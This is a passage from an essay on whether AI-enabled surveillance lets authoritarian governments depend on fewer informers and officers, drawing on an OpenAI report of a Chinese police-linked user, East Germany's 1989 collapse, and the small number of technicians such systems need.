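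Others expect rulers to go on depending on people. Pei, for example, thinks technology adds to the labour of Chinese surveillance. OpenAI's account of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement also suggests continued dependence on people. He asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister and to edit status reports on other covert operations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the company saw evidence of a "resource-intensive" police effort to suppress dissent. The police evidently still used a lot of people, but one of them was trying to hand part of his work to a language model, so present staffing is a poor guide to how many people such work will need in a few years.

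Optimists about automation are mostly talking about noticing and identifying people, while sceptics are mostly talking about everything that comes afterwards, so they disagree less than they seem to. AI in 2026 can already replace many informers who report on opinions and routine behaviour, and it can take over some desk work. It is much further from replacing officers who search flats, question suspects and face crowds. East Germany's leaders were short of people willing to use force in October 1989, and better software for reading messages would not have saved them.

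Automated surveillance also needs engineers to maintain it, companies to supply the data and somebody to write the model's instructions. Sania and her colleagues stress that the harm comes from choices by developers, administrators and users, so all of them could in principle refuse. But they would be far fewer than the informers were, and a government can pay, vet and watch 5,000 technicians much more easily than 189,000 informers. Still, a few hundred technicians walking out could harm the government more than a few hundred neighbours ceasing to inform.
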